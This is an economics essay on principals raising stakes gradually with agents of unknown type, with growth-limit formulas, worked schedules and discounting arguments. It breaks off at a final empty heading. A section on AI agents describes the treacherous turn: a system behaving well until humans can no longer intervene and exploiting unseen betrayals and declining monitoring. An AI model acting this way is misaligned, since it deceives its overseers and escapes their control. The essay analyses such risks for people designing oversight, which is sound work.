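# Whether a principal can commit to a slow schedule of rising stakes

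## The principal, the agent and rising stakes

People often start small with someone whose intentions are unclear. They entrust a little, see what happens, then entrust more. A manager does not know whether a new employee will shirk once nobody checks his work, so she gives him a minor project rather than one that could bankrupt the firm. If that goes well, she gives him a bigger one. Lenders do the same with small first loans, and buyers with small first orders. They hope that anyone who is going to cheat will do it early, while little is at stake.

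A manager who plans to raise the stakes slowly has good reason to drop the plan once the early rounds go well. After three clean projects, she and the employee would both like him to have the big account now, and more waiting looks like a pure loss to both. But a dishonest employee can anticipate this from his first day. If he expects three clean projects to win him the big account, he will deliver them, and the manager will learn nothing about his honesty from them. The slow plan therefore works only if he believes she will stick to it.

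In economics, the principal is the party who decides how much to entrust to another party, the agent. The stake is what she entrusts in a given period. The schedule is the planned sequence of stakes, with each step conditional on the agent's good conduct so far.

### The trust game

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, reduce the problem to a simple game. Time runs in periods. In each period the principal picks a stake α between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything). The agent sees the stake and either cooperates or betrays. With the length of a period set to one, the payoffs are these:

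| The agent | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | α | α | the next period |
| betrays | αx | −αc | the relationship ends |

The number x is the agent's gain from betrayal per unit of stake, and c is the principal's loss. Only the agent knows x, but the principal knows how likely each value is. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. For convenience, Hua and Watson end the game at the first betrayal. If play went on, the principal would know that the agent was willing to betray her and could set the stake to 0 from then on.

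If the stake never changes, an agent that cooperates for ever collects α + δα + δ²α + … = α/(1−δ), while an agent that betrays at once collects αx. The α cancels, so cooperation is at least as good exactly when x ≤ 1/(1−δ). An agent on or below that line is a good type, and an agent above it is a bad type. With δ = 0.9 the line lies at 10. At full stake, an agent with x = 8 prefers the 10 it gets from lasting cooperation to the 8 it gets from betrayal, while an agent with x = 20 takes the 20. A good type may be entirely selfish, because lasting cooperation is worth at least as much to it as betrayal. Patience matters as well as temptation, since raising δ to 0.95 moves the line up to 20.

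Because α cancels, no stake is small enough to turn a bad type into a good one, but a smaller stake reduces the principal's loss from betrayal. If the stake stays at 0.05 forever, the agent with x = 20 betrays in the first period and gains 1, while the principal loses 0.05c. However, a principal who kept the stake at 0.05 would also gain very little from good types, since lasting cooperation would be worth 0.5 to her, compared with 10 at full stake.

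### Screening, commitment and renegotiation

Screening means setting terms that lead bad types to reveal themselves by what they do. To see why it takes time, suppose four agents in ten are good, the other six have x = 20, and c is also 20. Full trust from the start gives the principal 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so she would rather not deal at all. A constant stake of 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.4, but she still loses. She can profit only by raising the stake for the agents who remain after the bad ones have gone.

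Now suppose the principal plans a stake of 0.05 in the first period and 1 in the second. A bad agent can gain 1 by betraying now, or 0.05 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.05 by cooperating once and betraying at full stake, and therefore waits. Everyone cooperates in the first period, so the principal learns nothing and full trust is still worth −8. The stake must rise slowly enough that a bad type prefers to betray now, and the fastest such rise is that type's growth limit. Hua and Watson prove that a principal who can start small can sustain cooperation with good types however rare they are, whereas one who could choose only between 0 and 1 would have to turn everyone away once good types became rare enough.

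In one of Hua and Watson's numerical examples, about 38% of agents are good, and the stake rises gradually until it reaches its full level of 1 in period 30. All bad agents betray in period 1, so from period 2 onward the principal is certain that she faces a good one. The slow rise was meant to discourage bad agents from waiting to betray, and they have now left. Each additional period below the full stake lowers her payoff without telling her anything new about the agent, so she wants to jump from period 2 straight to period 30. But at the outset, she prefers a schedule of this form to any other if she loses more from a betrayal than even the worst agent gains.

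A plan can therefore be best for the principal in period 1 and unattractive to her in period 2, even though nothing has gone wrong and her preferences are the same. In period 1, the low stakes planned for periods 2 to 29 influence what bad types do. By period 2 that influence is over, and keeping the stakes low only leaves her worse off. Commitment is the principal's ability to carry out the plan anyway.

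The principal could promise a slow climb and then jump to high stakes. This works if the agent believes the promise, but an agent who sees through it has no stable expectation to hold. If bad types expect the jump, they wait, so a clean record tells the principal nothing and, with the numbers above, she no longer wants to jump. If they expect no jump, they betray early, which makes a clean record informative and gives her a reason to jump after all. To avoid this problem, Hua and Watson look for schedules that the principal never gains by changing midway, which they call alteration-proof.

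The principal can also be tempted to stall, holding the stake where it is when it is due to rise. In another of their examples, every bad type cooperates until period 30, when the stake reaches 1 and they all betray. As that period approaches, the principal would rather repeat period 29, when everyone still cooperates.

Renegotiation is a change of plan midway that happens because everyone who could block it now prefers the change. No type of agent likes the stalls that tempt the principal, so an agent who could block them would resist. But Hua and Watson show that whenever the principal wants to jump ahead, every type of agent does too, because good types earn more and bad types have more to take. A contract between the principal and the agent is therefore poor protection against jumping ahead, since both would agree to amend it.

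### Where the models come from

The idea that only conduct can establish reliability goes back in this literature to Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, who also asked when an agent gains by exploiting the reputation it has built. In one of his models, a lender makes growing loans to a borrower who may be friend or enemy. As Ghosh and Ray (2023) recount in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, their 1996 model lets a cheat leave and find a new partner who knows nothing of the past, so the main penalty for cheating is another slow start. Each pair would like to skip its own slow start while everyone else keeps theirs, but if all pairs do so, the penalty disappears. Their paradoxical remedy is to add some habitual cheats to the population, which gives every pair its own reason to be careful. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied two partners who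 are unsure of each other and set the stakes jointly, and showed that a strong renegotiation condition selects a single path that starts small. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, published in a journal in 2002, studied the best arrangements for such partners without that condition and found that the types separate quickly. Comparing the two papers gives a first indication that commitment lets partners learn sooner whom they are dealing with. Hua and Watson then let the principal alone choose the stakes and allowed a whole range of bad types, some far more tempted than others. They cite an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, published in 2019, in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-period prisoner's dilemma started small in order to reach cooperation.

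### When the agent is an AI system

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as writing and running code, managing an inbox or placing trades. The principal may be the company that built the system or a customer who uses it. The stake is roughly how much damage the system could do before somebody stopped it, which depends on several quite different factors.

The most obvious way to raise the stakes is to give the agent more permissions and access. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that when a coding agent moves from editing and testing to publishing its changes, its next action has far heavier consequences, even though the program and its tools may be exactly the same. Access to passwords, network connections and customer data raises the stakes in the same way.

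The stake also includes how long an agent runs unsupervised. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, seem to start small without being told to. According to the news site The Decoder, new users let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and they grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic can also raise the stake for many users at once. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a default setting for most subscription plans under which the agent works for longer stretches without stopping for approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more packages of code changes. The 25% figure is one estimate of the output a principal forgoes by keeping the stake low.

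Money and the number of copies also belong on the list. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for legal entities through which AI systems could hold assets, and considers the worry that these assets might hasten a betrayal by a system that had behaved well until then. A thousand copies of one model share whatever disposition training gave it, so a principal who deploys them does not spread her risk as she would by hiring a thousand people.

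Combining all of this into a single α simplifies the mathematics but is risky in practice. A company that doubles its system's running time has raised the stake, even if it keeps the system's permissions frozen.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) suggest in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that talk of an AI system's preferences can be shorthand for coherent behaviour, with no claim about an inner life. On that reading, x and δ can apply to a machine. In one of their examples, a designer tests a system whose capabilities and aims are both uncertain, then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the tests let her do as well as if she had known both. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the tests don't help, and she can do no better than give every system the same permissions. The paper assumes throughout that the designer can commit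 to her rule in advance, which a principal in the trust game can't do unless she finds some means of commitment.

In AI safety, a bad type's delayed betrayal is called a treacherous turn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a system that appears aligned until it has enough capability or autonomy that humans can no longer intervene. Such a system has more reason to wait than the bad type in the trust game, where the gain from betrayal grows only in proportion to the stake and the principal can always end the relationship. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that AI agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives as employees do, which is a fair objection to the analogy with the manager. A system that gives no weight to the future has δ = 0, so it counts as bad whenever x exceeds 1. But it also betrays at the first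 opportunity, when the stake is smallest, so slow schedules are needed only for systems that can wait.

The game fits AI systems loosely in two places. One is that the principal in the game learns of every betrayal immediately, whereas an AI system's betrayal may go unseen. Suppose she catches each betrayal with probability q and otherwise carries on as before. At a constant stake, the value of x that separates good types from bad then falls from 1/(1−δ) to (1−δ(1−q))/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it falls from 10 to 5.5, so the agent with x = 8, a good type when every betrayal is seen, becomes a bad type when half go unseen. A clean record is also weaker evidence that the agent is a good type, because it may include undetected betrayals.

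Worse, q tends to fall as trust grows. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring: a player checks its partner only occasionally once the partner has passed a threshold of good conduct. This strategy does well in simulations across a wide range of social interactions, but the paper notes the danger of AI systems that misbehave once close monitoring stops. When the stake is unsupervised running time, raising α itself lowers q. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee close monitoring either. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, by Anthropic's count, and although most of the requests are probably harmless, the company suspects that users approve them out of habit.

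The game also fits loosely because a new model version is a new agent. In the game x stays fixed, so each clean round is evidence about the same opponent. AI companies replace their models, and between replacements they change instructions, tools and memory. Zhang and Zhang argue that successful past behaviour does not establish that a successor should inherit the trust placed in its predecessor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly proposes autonomy certificates that a developer would have to renew whenever the agent's technical specifications or operating environment changed. Returning to the lowest stake after every update would be excessive, since a successor built in much the same way probably resembles the old model to some degree. The degree of resemblance is an empirical question, and the trust game has no term for it.

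Replacement also affects the agent's incentives. If a system gives weight only to what happens while it is running, the prospect of replacement acts like a lower δ, so more systems count as bad types, but those bad types have less reason to wait. If a system has aims that its successor would also pursue, replacement hardly shortens its horizon.

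## Working out how slow the schedule must be, and what is gained by breaking it

### The growth limit

A bad agent is going to betray at some point, so all it has to decide is when. Suppose the stake is α now and will be α′ next period. If the agent betrays now, it takes αx. If it waits one period, it earns α for cooperating and then takes α′x, which is worth δα′x to it today. Betraying now is at least as good when

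αx ≥ α + δα′x,

which rearranges to

α′ ≤ α(x − 1)/(δx).

The next stake can therefore be at most (x − 1)/(δx) times the current one. Hua and Watson reach the same ratio by finding when an agent is indifferent between betraying in one period and in the next. For an agent with δ = 0.9 and x = 20, the ratio is 19/18, so the stake can rise by at most about 5.6% a period.

Comparing neighbouring periods is enough. If every rise stays within the limit, betraying in period 1 is at least as good as betraying in period 2, which is at least as good as betraying in period 3, and so on.

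An impatient agent dislikes postponing its betrayal, but waiting one more period earns it another period's pay for cooperating. When periods are very short, the limit becomes r − 1/x, where r is the agent's discount rate and reflects what it loses by delaying, and 1/x is the pay for cooperating as a share of what the agent could take by betraying.

The formula does not depend on c, the principal's loss from a betrayal. If that loss were ten times as large, she might want to start at lower stakes or not deal at all, but the fastest rise that still drives bad agents out would be the same.

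A schedule that breaks the limit also starts lower than it needs to. An agent with x = 20 that expects full stakes in the second period waits at any first stake up to about 0.95, so a principal who starts at 0.05 gives up most of a period's income for nothing. One of Hua and Watson's illustrations has a milder version of this fault. Every type of agent strictly prefers to cooperate in the early periods, so the principal could raise some of those stakes and earn more without provoking any betrayals.

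### Which bad agent sets the pace

The growth limit rises with x, so a more tempted agent tolerates a faster rise. This seems backwards at first. But an agent that gains hugely from betrayal earns relatively little by cooperating for another period, so it won't wait unless the stake is about to go up a lot. A mildly tempted agent loses almost nothing by waiting, and a small rise is enough to persuade it. With δ = 0.9, where every agent above x = 10 is bad, the limits are these:

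| Agent's gain from betrayal, x | Growth limit per period | Periods to climb from 0.1975 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0% | 162 |
| 12 | 1.9% | 89 |
| 20 | 5.6% | 30 |
| 40 | 8.3% | 21 |

To drive out all the bad agents at once, the principal has to stay within the limit of the least tempted one, which can make the schedule very slow. At x = 10 the limit is zero, and an agent with x just above 10 will wait for almost any rise. Hua and Watson mostly avoid the problem by assuming a gap between the good types and the least tempted bad type. Without the gap, they find outcomes in which some bad agents have still not betrayed, however late the period.

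They also prove that a more tempted agent never betrays later than a less tempted one. In the population used for their illustrations, x runs from about 11.5 to 30 among the bad types, and δ is about 0.905. By the formula, a steady rise of 0.9% a period or less drives all of them out at once, while a steady rise of more than 6.8% makes all of them wait. At any speed in between, the most tempted leave and the rest stay with clean records. Those who remain are less tempted but no less harmful, since in this game the principal loses the same amount per unit of stake whoever betrays her.

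The limit is also sensitive to the agent's patience. For x = 20, it falls from 5.6% at δ = 0.9 to 2.2% at δ = 0.93, and to zero at δ = 0.95, where the agent becomes a good type. A principal who slightly underestimates her agent's patience may therefore raise the stakes at more than twice the speed that would make it leave.

### A schedule of thirty periods

Suppose half of all agents are good, every bad one has x = 20, and the principal loses c = 12 per unit of stake when an agent betrays her. Both sides have δ = 0.9. If she trusts fully from the start, she gains 10 with a good agent and loses 12 with a bad one, for an average of −1.

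If she starts at 0.1975 and raises the stake by 5.6% a period, she reaches 1 after 30 periods. A bad agent is then indifferent about when to betray. We assume for now that it betrays in the first period, which she could ensure by raising the stake very slightly more slowly. Valued at the outset, a good agent brings her 3.10 during the climb and 0.42 from full stakes afterwards, about 3.53 in total. With a bad agent, she loses 12 × 0.1975 = 2.37. If the agent is equally likely to be good or bad, the plan is worth about 0.58.

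The growth limit determines how fast to raise the stakes but not where to start. With these numbers, the best start is about 0.40, from which the climb takes 17 periods and the plan is worth 0.76. Starting near 0.05 lengthens the climb to 55 periods and cuts the value to 0.19. A start near 0.20 is lower than is best on average and gives up 0.18 in value, but it halves the loss a bad agent can cause, from about 4.8 to 2.4. That looks like a reasonable trade, especially if the principal isn't sure about c.

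The principal could also use a plain probation, with one low stake for a fixed time and then full trust. At a stake of 0.1975, the probation must last 21 periods for a bad agent to prefer betraying in the first period to waiting for full trust. Full trust comes sooner than under the gradual climb, but the plan is worth only 0.24 because the stake stays at its lowest level throughout the probation. For a given starting stake, if she wants bad agents to leave immediately, climbing at the growth limit earns her more than any other path.

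That conclusion depends on her seeing every betrayal. *Under Suspicion* (Kolb and Madsen, 2023) studies an organisation that suspects an agent of secretly undermining it. The agent can do so repeatedly, and the organisation detects it only some of the time. If the organisation can commit, its best plan is to raise the stakes gradually until it trusts the agent, then jump to a higher level. A sudden rise therefore does not by itself show that a principal has broken her schedule, because she may have planned it from the start and set it late enough to leave the agent's early incentives intact.

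Slow screening also doesn't benefit the principal when too few agents are good. In this example, she gains from full trust when more than about 55% of agents are good, and from the gradual climb, with all bad agents leaving at once, when more than 37.5% are. Below that, lowering the first stake doesn't help, because it shrinks her later gains from good agents along with her early losses. Hua and Watson show that cooperation survives however rare good agents are, but their result requires some bad agents to leave later.

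### The pull to jump ahead

If bad agents betray at once, an agent's cooperation in period 1 tells the principal that he is good. Keeping to the plan is then worth about 3.7 to her, while jumping to full stakes is worth 10. By staying cautious for the remaining 28 or so periods, she would give up almost two thirds of what the relationship could be worth. To deter her from jumping, a penalty would have to exceed the gain of about 6.3.

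The gain shrinks as the schedule goes on:

| Period | Stake under the plan | Value of keeping to the plan | Gain from jumping to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 3.70 | 6.30 |
| 11 | 0.34 | 5.57 | 4.43 |
| 21 | 0.58 | 8.16 | 1.84 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 9.95 | 0.05 |

The principal has the most reason to break the schedule in period 2, right after the first clean round. Later she has less reason to, because most of the waiting is behind her. A rival who might overtake her while she waits would add to the temptation.

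A bad agent can do the same calculation. Betraying in period 1 gets it 20 × 0.1975 = 3.95. If it expects full stakes in period 2, it can get 0.1975 + 0.9 × 20, or about 18.2, by cooperating once and then betraying. So it cooperates in period 1, the principal learns nothing from that round, and full stakes are still worth −1 to her.

The principal profits from breaking the schedule only as long as bad agents believe that she won't. Valued from period 1, the whole arrangement is worth about 3.4 to her if the jump in stakes surprises the agent, nearly six times what she gets by keeping her word, but −0.70 if the agent expects the jump and she makes it anyway.

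Bad agents have to believe almost completely that the principal will keep to the schedule. Because the plan climbs exactly at the growth limit, any chance of a jump makes a bad agent wait. Climbing more slowly would leave her only a little margin. Suppose she promises never to raise the stake above 0.1975. A bad agent still waits if it thinks there is more than about a 1.4% chance that she will go to full stakes in period 2, even if it expects her never to raise the stake after that. Starting lower makes this worse, because the gain from waiting is then larger compared with what the agent can take now. With a start of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.3%. Most promises made by managers or companies are less reliable than that, and an agent that knows anything about the principal's situation will know this.

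The principal has the same incentive to skip ahead in Hua and Watson's example of the jump from period 2 to period 30, where the bad types differ in how tempted they are.

### The pull to stall

At exactly the growth limit, a bad agent does equally well by betraying in period 1 or at the top, so the same 30-period schedule can also play out with all bad agents waiting for the top. Everybody then cooperates for 30 periods, and the principal earns 3.10 in present value whether her agent is good or bad. In period 31 the stake reaches 1 and the bad agents betray. She expects −1 at that point, which is only −0.04 when discounted to the start. The plan is worth about 3.1, more than five times its value when the bad agents betray in period 1.

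The schedule's value to the principal rises to about 4.6 in period 17, falls to 2.9 by period 26 and to 0.05 by period 30, and then drops to −1. She has learned nothing from thirty clean periods, because a bad agent would have produced the same record. When the last rise is due, she would do better to repeat the previous stake of 0.95 for one more period. She then earns 0.95 and puts off the −1, which comes to 0.05 in total. After that period she is in the same position and wants to repeat the stake again. Stalling is better for her than following the schedule from about period 18 onwards. In Hua and Watson's corresponding illustration, the principal likewise prefers to go back from period 30 to period 29.

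Stalling defeats the plan, even though holding back is sensible in itself when half of the remaining agents are about to betray her. The bad agents were waiting only for the final rise. If they expect her to stall for one period at 0.95, they get 18.95 by betraying as soon as they reach that stake, but only 18.0 by waiting out the stall. So they betray a period earlier, at nearly full stakes, which gives her a reason to stall even earlier. A schedule that lets bad agents leave a few at a time can avoid giving her a reason to stall and them a reason to betray early.

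Suppose a principal has a single agent, who behaves well in the first round. If bad agents had planned to betray at once, hers is certainly good. If they had planned to wait, hers is as likely to be bad as before. She should raise the stakes sharply in the first case and keep them low in the second, but she can't tell which case she is in because the agent's record is the same in both. With many independent agents, she could count how many betrayed in the first round. If about half did, the rest are probably good. If none did, she has learned only that the bad ones are all waiting.

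### Whether a late loss should count for less

On paper, the waiting version of the plan is far better for the principal than the version that screens. Part of the advantage is a real gain, because bad agents do 30 periods of useful work, but part of it comes from discounting. At δ = 0.9, a loss in period 31 counts for 4.2% of the same loss today, so the loss of 12 that a bad agent causes at the top stakes counts as 0.51. If she could commit to the plan, it would be worth about 2.6 to her even if every agent were bad.

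The growth limit depends on the agent's δ, which the principal can only try to predict, while the value of the plan depends on her own δ, which she has to justify.

Heavy discounting can make sense for money. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the usual argument that money spent on one project could have earned a return in another. If the principal's funds grow by 11% a period, then 0.51 set aside now will cover a loss of 12 in period 31. This works only if money can make up for the loss, which it can't when people have died or secret data has leaked.

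A better reason to discount harm is that it may never happen. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of not surviving produces discounting even without impatience. Likewise, if the relationship has a 10% chance each period of ending for unrelated reasons, only about 4% of relationships last until the stake reaches 1, and the discount is exactly right. But this holds only if the ending also removes the danger. The late betrayal cannot occur if a customer cancels the service and the agent loses its access, but it still can if the manager merely moves to another job.

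Growiec and Prettner also conclude that people who take the risk of human extinction seriously become more impatient, which leaves them with less reason to pay for preventing it. A principal would make a worse mistake if she lowered her δ because she feared what the agent might do at full stakes. Her estimate already includes the chance of betrayal. If she also included it in δ, the loss would look smaller the more she feared betrayal.

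That leaves impatience, the view that a harm matters less simply because it comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejects this view and holds that timing alone is morally neutral. He grants that distance in time often correlates with facts that do matter, but finds the correlation too rough to justify a discount rate. This suggests basing the schedule on an estimate of the chance that the relationship ends early, instead of a general discount.

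Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, argues that people are permitted to care less about later generations because their ties to them are weaker. Parfit had objected that weaker ties don't justify inflicting grave harm, and Mogensen replies that special relationships seem to matter even in such cases. The argument has little bearing on a schedule that lasts months or a few years, because a betrayal in period 31 would harm mostly the same people as one in period 1, and her ties to them will hardly have weakened.

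Not discounting at all has its own problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth from advanced AI against the risk of extinction, points out that without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, while one that ends at any date has only finite value. A principal who reasoned like this could not weigh even a tiny chance of extinction against any finite benefit. Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that an arbitrarily small positive discount rate, which could be far below 10% a period, is enough to remove worries about infinite futures.

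The principal can instead discount her ordinary income at 10% and an irreversible loss at some lower rate. If she doesn't discount the loss at all, the value of the waiting plan falls from 3.1 to about −2.7, while that of the screening plan stays at 0.58 because its losses come in the first period. The two plans are worth the same if a loss in period 31 counts for about 46% of a loss today, a discount rate of roughly 2.6% a period. The rates of pure time preference that Greaves collects from governments and economists run from 0 to 2% a year. Even if each period lasted a year, a rate of 2% would leave the late loss with 55% of its weight, and the screening plan would still be better. If each period lasted a week, the loss would keep about 99% of its weight.

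## Finding a schedule that holds without a commitment

Both versions of the thirty-period schedule fail because the bad agents all leave at once, either in the first period or when the stakes are highest. For the principal to follow a schedule without committing to it, the bad agents have to leave a few at a time. At any point, the principal would then risk a large loss by jumping to higher stakes, because enough bad agents remain, but enough are leaving to make the next scheduled rise worthwhile.

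### What the principal may change

Hua and Watson turn this idea into a test. Suppose a plan has reached period 10. The principal may choose any stake for that period, and in period 11 she may resume the plan at any point from period 10 onwards. Resuming at period 10 stalls the plan for one period, resuming at period 11 changes only the stake in period 10, and resuming at period 15 skips four periods.

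To resume the plan at period 15, she must face the same mix of agents that it would have left her with by then. Her stake in period 10 must therefore drive out every bad agent who was due to leave in periods 10 to 14, while everyone else still prefers to stay. The stake planned for period 14 does this. She avoids the wait, but the same agents still betray her, most of them at a higher stake than she had planned.

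A plan is alteration-proof if, in every period it reaches, no such change would make the principal better off from then on. The plan in which all bad agents leave in period 1 fails this test because a jump from period 2 to period 30 drives out no one, so she loses nothing by it.

It is enough to check jumps and stalls of a single period. Suppose that in period 10 the principal has ruled out a jump of three periods and is considering four. The extra period raises the stake at which bad agents betray her, and all those due to leave in periods 10 to 14 would betray her at that higher stake. In period 13, a one-period jump would have a similar benefit to that of the extra period, but fewer bad agents would be left to betray her. If the one-period jump isn't worthwhile in period 13, the four-period jump can't be worthwhile in period 10. Hua and Watson prove this and apply it step by step to jumps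 of any length.

A long stall is a series of one-period stalls. The principal gains nothing by stalling if the rest of the plan is worth at least as much as repeating the previous stake forever with everyone cooperating. If that holds, repeating the stake ten times is no better than repeating it once. She also can't go back to a point before some of the bad agents left, because they won't return.

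The test also determines how the stake rises. Once the last bad agent has left, the stake must be 1, and good agents never betray. Until then, the stake must rise at exactly the growth limit of the most tempted agent who remains after each period. If it rose more slowly, the principal could raise an earlier stake without provoking any extra betrayals.

### Repairing the thirty-period schedule

The earlier example needs little change. Half of all agents are good, c is 12, δ is 0.9, and the bad agents' gains from betrayal now differ very slightly around x = 20. The stake starts at 0.22, rises by about 5.6% a period and reaches 1 in period 29, much as before. But now about 2.4% of the remaining agents betray in each period (1.5% in the first), starting with the most tempted.

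In period 2, the rest of this plan is worth 2.20 to the principal. Repeating the first stake forever, with everyone cooperating, would be worth 0.22/(1 − 0.9) = 2.20, the same amount, so she has no reason to stall. If she jumps to full stakes, she expects −0.83, because only about 51% of the remaining agents are good. In the version where all the bad agents left in period 1, the same jump would have gained her 6.30.

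The principal stays cautious after her agent's clean first round because she has learned very little from it. Under this plan, the chance that an agent with a clean record is good rises slowly from 50% to 100% over 29 periods.

The drawback is that some bad agents betray late. They do so at an average stake of about 0.48, and about one in forty waits until the stake is 1. A principal who could not survive a single betrayal at full stakes should not use this schedule, even though she would not want to break it.

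### The schedule that remains when periods are short

For periods of a given length, more than one schedule can pass the test. As the periods get shorter, these schedules become more and more alike, and Hua and Watson prove that they converge on a single one. Its stake starts above zero, rises gradually and reaches 1 after a finite time. Bad agents drop out one after another, from the most tempted to the least. (Never trusting anyone can also pass a version of the test, but Hua and Watson set it aside because the principal and every type of agent would rather switch to the rising schedule.)

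Two equations determine this schedule. Let x now be the gain from betrayal of the most tempted agent still present, which falls over time. F(x) is the share of all agents whose gain is x or less, f is the corresponding density, and a prime marks a rate of change. As before, r is the discount rate, and cooperation at stake α pays α per unit of time. Then

α′/α = r − 1/x

α′/α = −(1 + rc) · f(x)x′/F(x).

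The first is the growth limit for very short periods, applied to the agent who is about to leave. It makes that agent indifferent between betraying now and betraying a moment later. As the remaining agents become less tempted, the limit falls and the stakes rise more slowly.

The second equation concerns the principal. In it, −f(x)x′/F(x) is the rate at which the remaining agents betray her, so the stake has to grow at 1 + rc times that rate. If 1% of the remaining agents betray her in a short interval, the stake rises by (1 + rc)% in that interval.

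This follows from a simple formula for what the rest of the schedule is worth to her at any moment:

v = α/r.

Holding the stake at α forever, with everyone cooperating, is also worth α/r, so the principal is indifferent between continuing and stalling at every moment before the stake reaches 1. If continuing were worth less than α/r, she would stall. If it were worth noticeably more, she would gain by moving slightly ahead of schedule, and in the limit of short periods this rules out any excess over α/r.

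The second equation comes from applying the value formula over a short time. Her income of α is the return that a discount rate of r requires on a value of α/r, so the gain from the rising stake must equal the expected loss from betrayals. The rise adds α′/r per unit of time. Each betrayal does her αc in damage and ends the relationship, which was worth α/r to her. If h is the rate of betrayal, then α′/r = h(αc + α/r), which rearranges to α′/α = (1 + rc)h.

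The second equation can also be solved without the first. Let p be the probability that an agent with a clean record is good. Then

α = p^(1 + rc).

The stake should therefore never exceed the principal's current estimate of the chance that her agent is good, and it should be further below that estimate the more a betrayal would harm her. This limit is a useful check on any proposed schedule, because someone who wants to entrust 80% of everything to an agent has to be at least 80% sure that the agent is good.

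The loss c doesn't affect any given agent's growth limit, but a larger c lowers this schedule's starting stake and spreads the departures over a longer time. The schedule's total length is proportional to 1 + rc.

### An example with numbers

Hua and Watson solve the case in which the bad agents' gains from betrayal are spread evenly between a lowest value a and a highest value b. In one of their examples r = 0.1, c = 1, a = 10.0105 and b = 30, and about a third of agents are good (33.37%). Agents with x up to 10 are good types. The schedule then looks like this:

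| Time | Most tempted agent still present, x | Chance that the agent is good | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 33% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 55% | 0.52 |
| 20 | 13.2 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 10.5 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 83 | 10.0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The stake rises by 6.7% per unit of time at first and by about 0.01% at the end. It passes 0.95 after about 41 units, so the principal spends half of the schedule on the last twentieth of the stake.

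If only 20.02% of agents are good, the stake starts at about 0.17 and takes 149 units to reach 1. If a third are good but c is 10 instead of 1, the stake starts at 0.11 and takes 151 units.

If the discount rate r is 10% a month, 83 units is about seven years, and if it is 10% a year, 83 units is 83 years. The schedule is so long in the second case because bad agents gain between ten and thirty years' worth of cooperation by betraying, and they are patient enough to wait for it.

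When a third of agents are good, the schedule is worth 2.99 to the principal at the outset, compared with 2.67 for full trust from the start. The advantage is small because c is small. If only one agent in twenty were good, she would lose 0.45 with full trust, while the schedule would start at 0.04 and still be worth 0.37.

Good agents bear much of the burden of this protection. In the example where a third of agents are good, each good agent gets about 5.0 from the schedule but would get 10 from immediate full trust. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) shows both theoretically and experimentally that gradualism sometimes leaves the two sides with less in total than all-or-nothing trust. The loss to good agents may help explain this finding, which otherwise seems at odds with the theory, because a schedule can benefit the principal while reducing the total.

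### What the missing commitment costs

A principal who can commit will usually want the bad agents to leave together. When betrayals would do her great harm, she wants the bad agents to leave at the start. Hua and Watson add that if she loses less from a betrayal than the least tempted bad agent gains, she prefers them to work until the stake is near its maximum and then all leave at about the same time.

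This fits the quick separation in Watson's paper on commitment, which he contrasts with the outcome in his paper on renegotiation. In the renegotiation paper, he also finds that stakes rise and types separate faster when both partners are uncertain than when only one is. The trust game has uncertainty on only one side, so its timetable may be too slow for two parties who are testing each other.

In the repaired thirty-period example, the schedule that needs no promise is worth about 2.1 to the principal at the outset. If everyone believed her promise, she could start the stake at 0.47, keep every bad agent working until it reached 1, and expect about 4.6. Reliable commitment would therefore be worth up to about 2.5 to her, more than she gets without it.

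That comparison discounts late losses at 10% a period, which is hard to defend when the harm is irreversible. If the principal counts every loss in full, the best waiting plan is worth slightly less than zero, and the schedule that holds without a commitment is worth only about 0.01. The plan that drives out all bad agents in the first period, at a stake of 0.1975, is still worth 0.58, but it is the one she most wants to abandon in period 2. She would also need a different alteration-proof schedule, because she would no longer be indifferent to stalling on the one computed with discounting. Still, commitment seems to matter most to a principal who fears harm she can't undo.

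### Why the schedule doesn't collapse

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase gave a well-known reason to expect that no gradual schedule could survive without commitment. A monopolist who sells a durable good would like to sell at a high price to the keenest buyers first and then cut the price for the rest, but buyers who expect the cut will wait for it. The more often she can change her price, the less she gains from starting high, and in the limit she sets a low price from the beginning.

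The principal seems to be in the same position. She can remove more bad agents and reach full cooperation with the good ones sooner by raising the stake faster. If she can revise the stake at every moment, one might expect her to go straight to a high stake and accept the betrayals.

Hua and Watson explain why she doesn't. A monopolist who cuts her price still makes money from the buyers this brings in, but a principal who raises the stake too fast suffers more betrayals at a higher stake. The principal also earns something from everyone who is still cooperating, even at a low stake, while a monopolist earns nothing from people who haven't bought yet.

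The income the principal earns while waiting is enough to keep her from rushing, even when betrayal does her no damage beyond ending the relationship. Hua and Watson also consider this case (c = 0), and she still starts small. By the formula above, her starting stake equals the probability that the agent is good, so if a third of agents are good, she starts at about a third. Damage from betrayal only makes her more cautious.

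### The same problem between new partners

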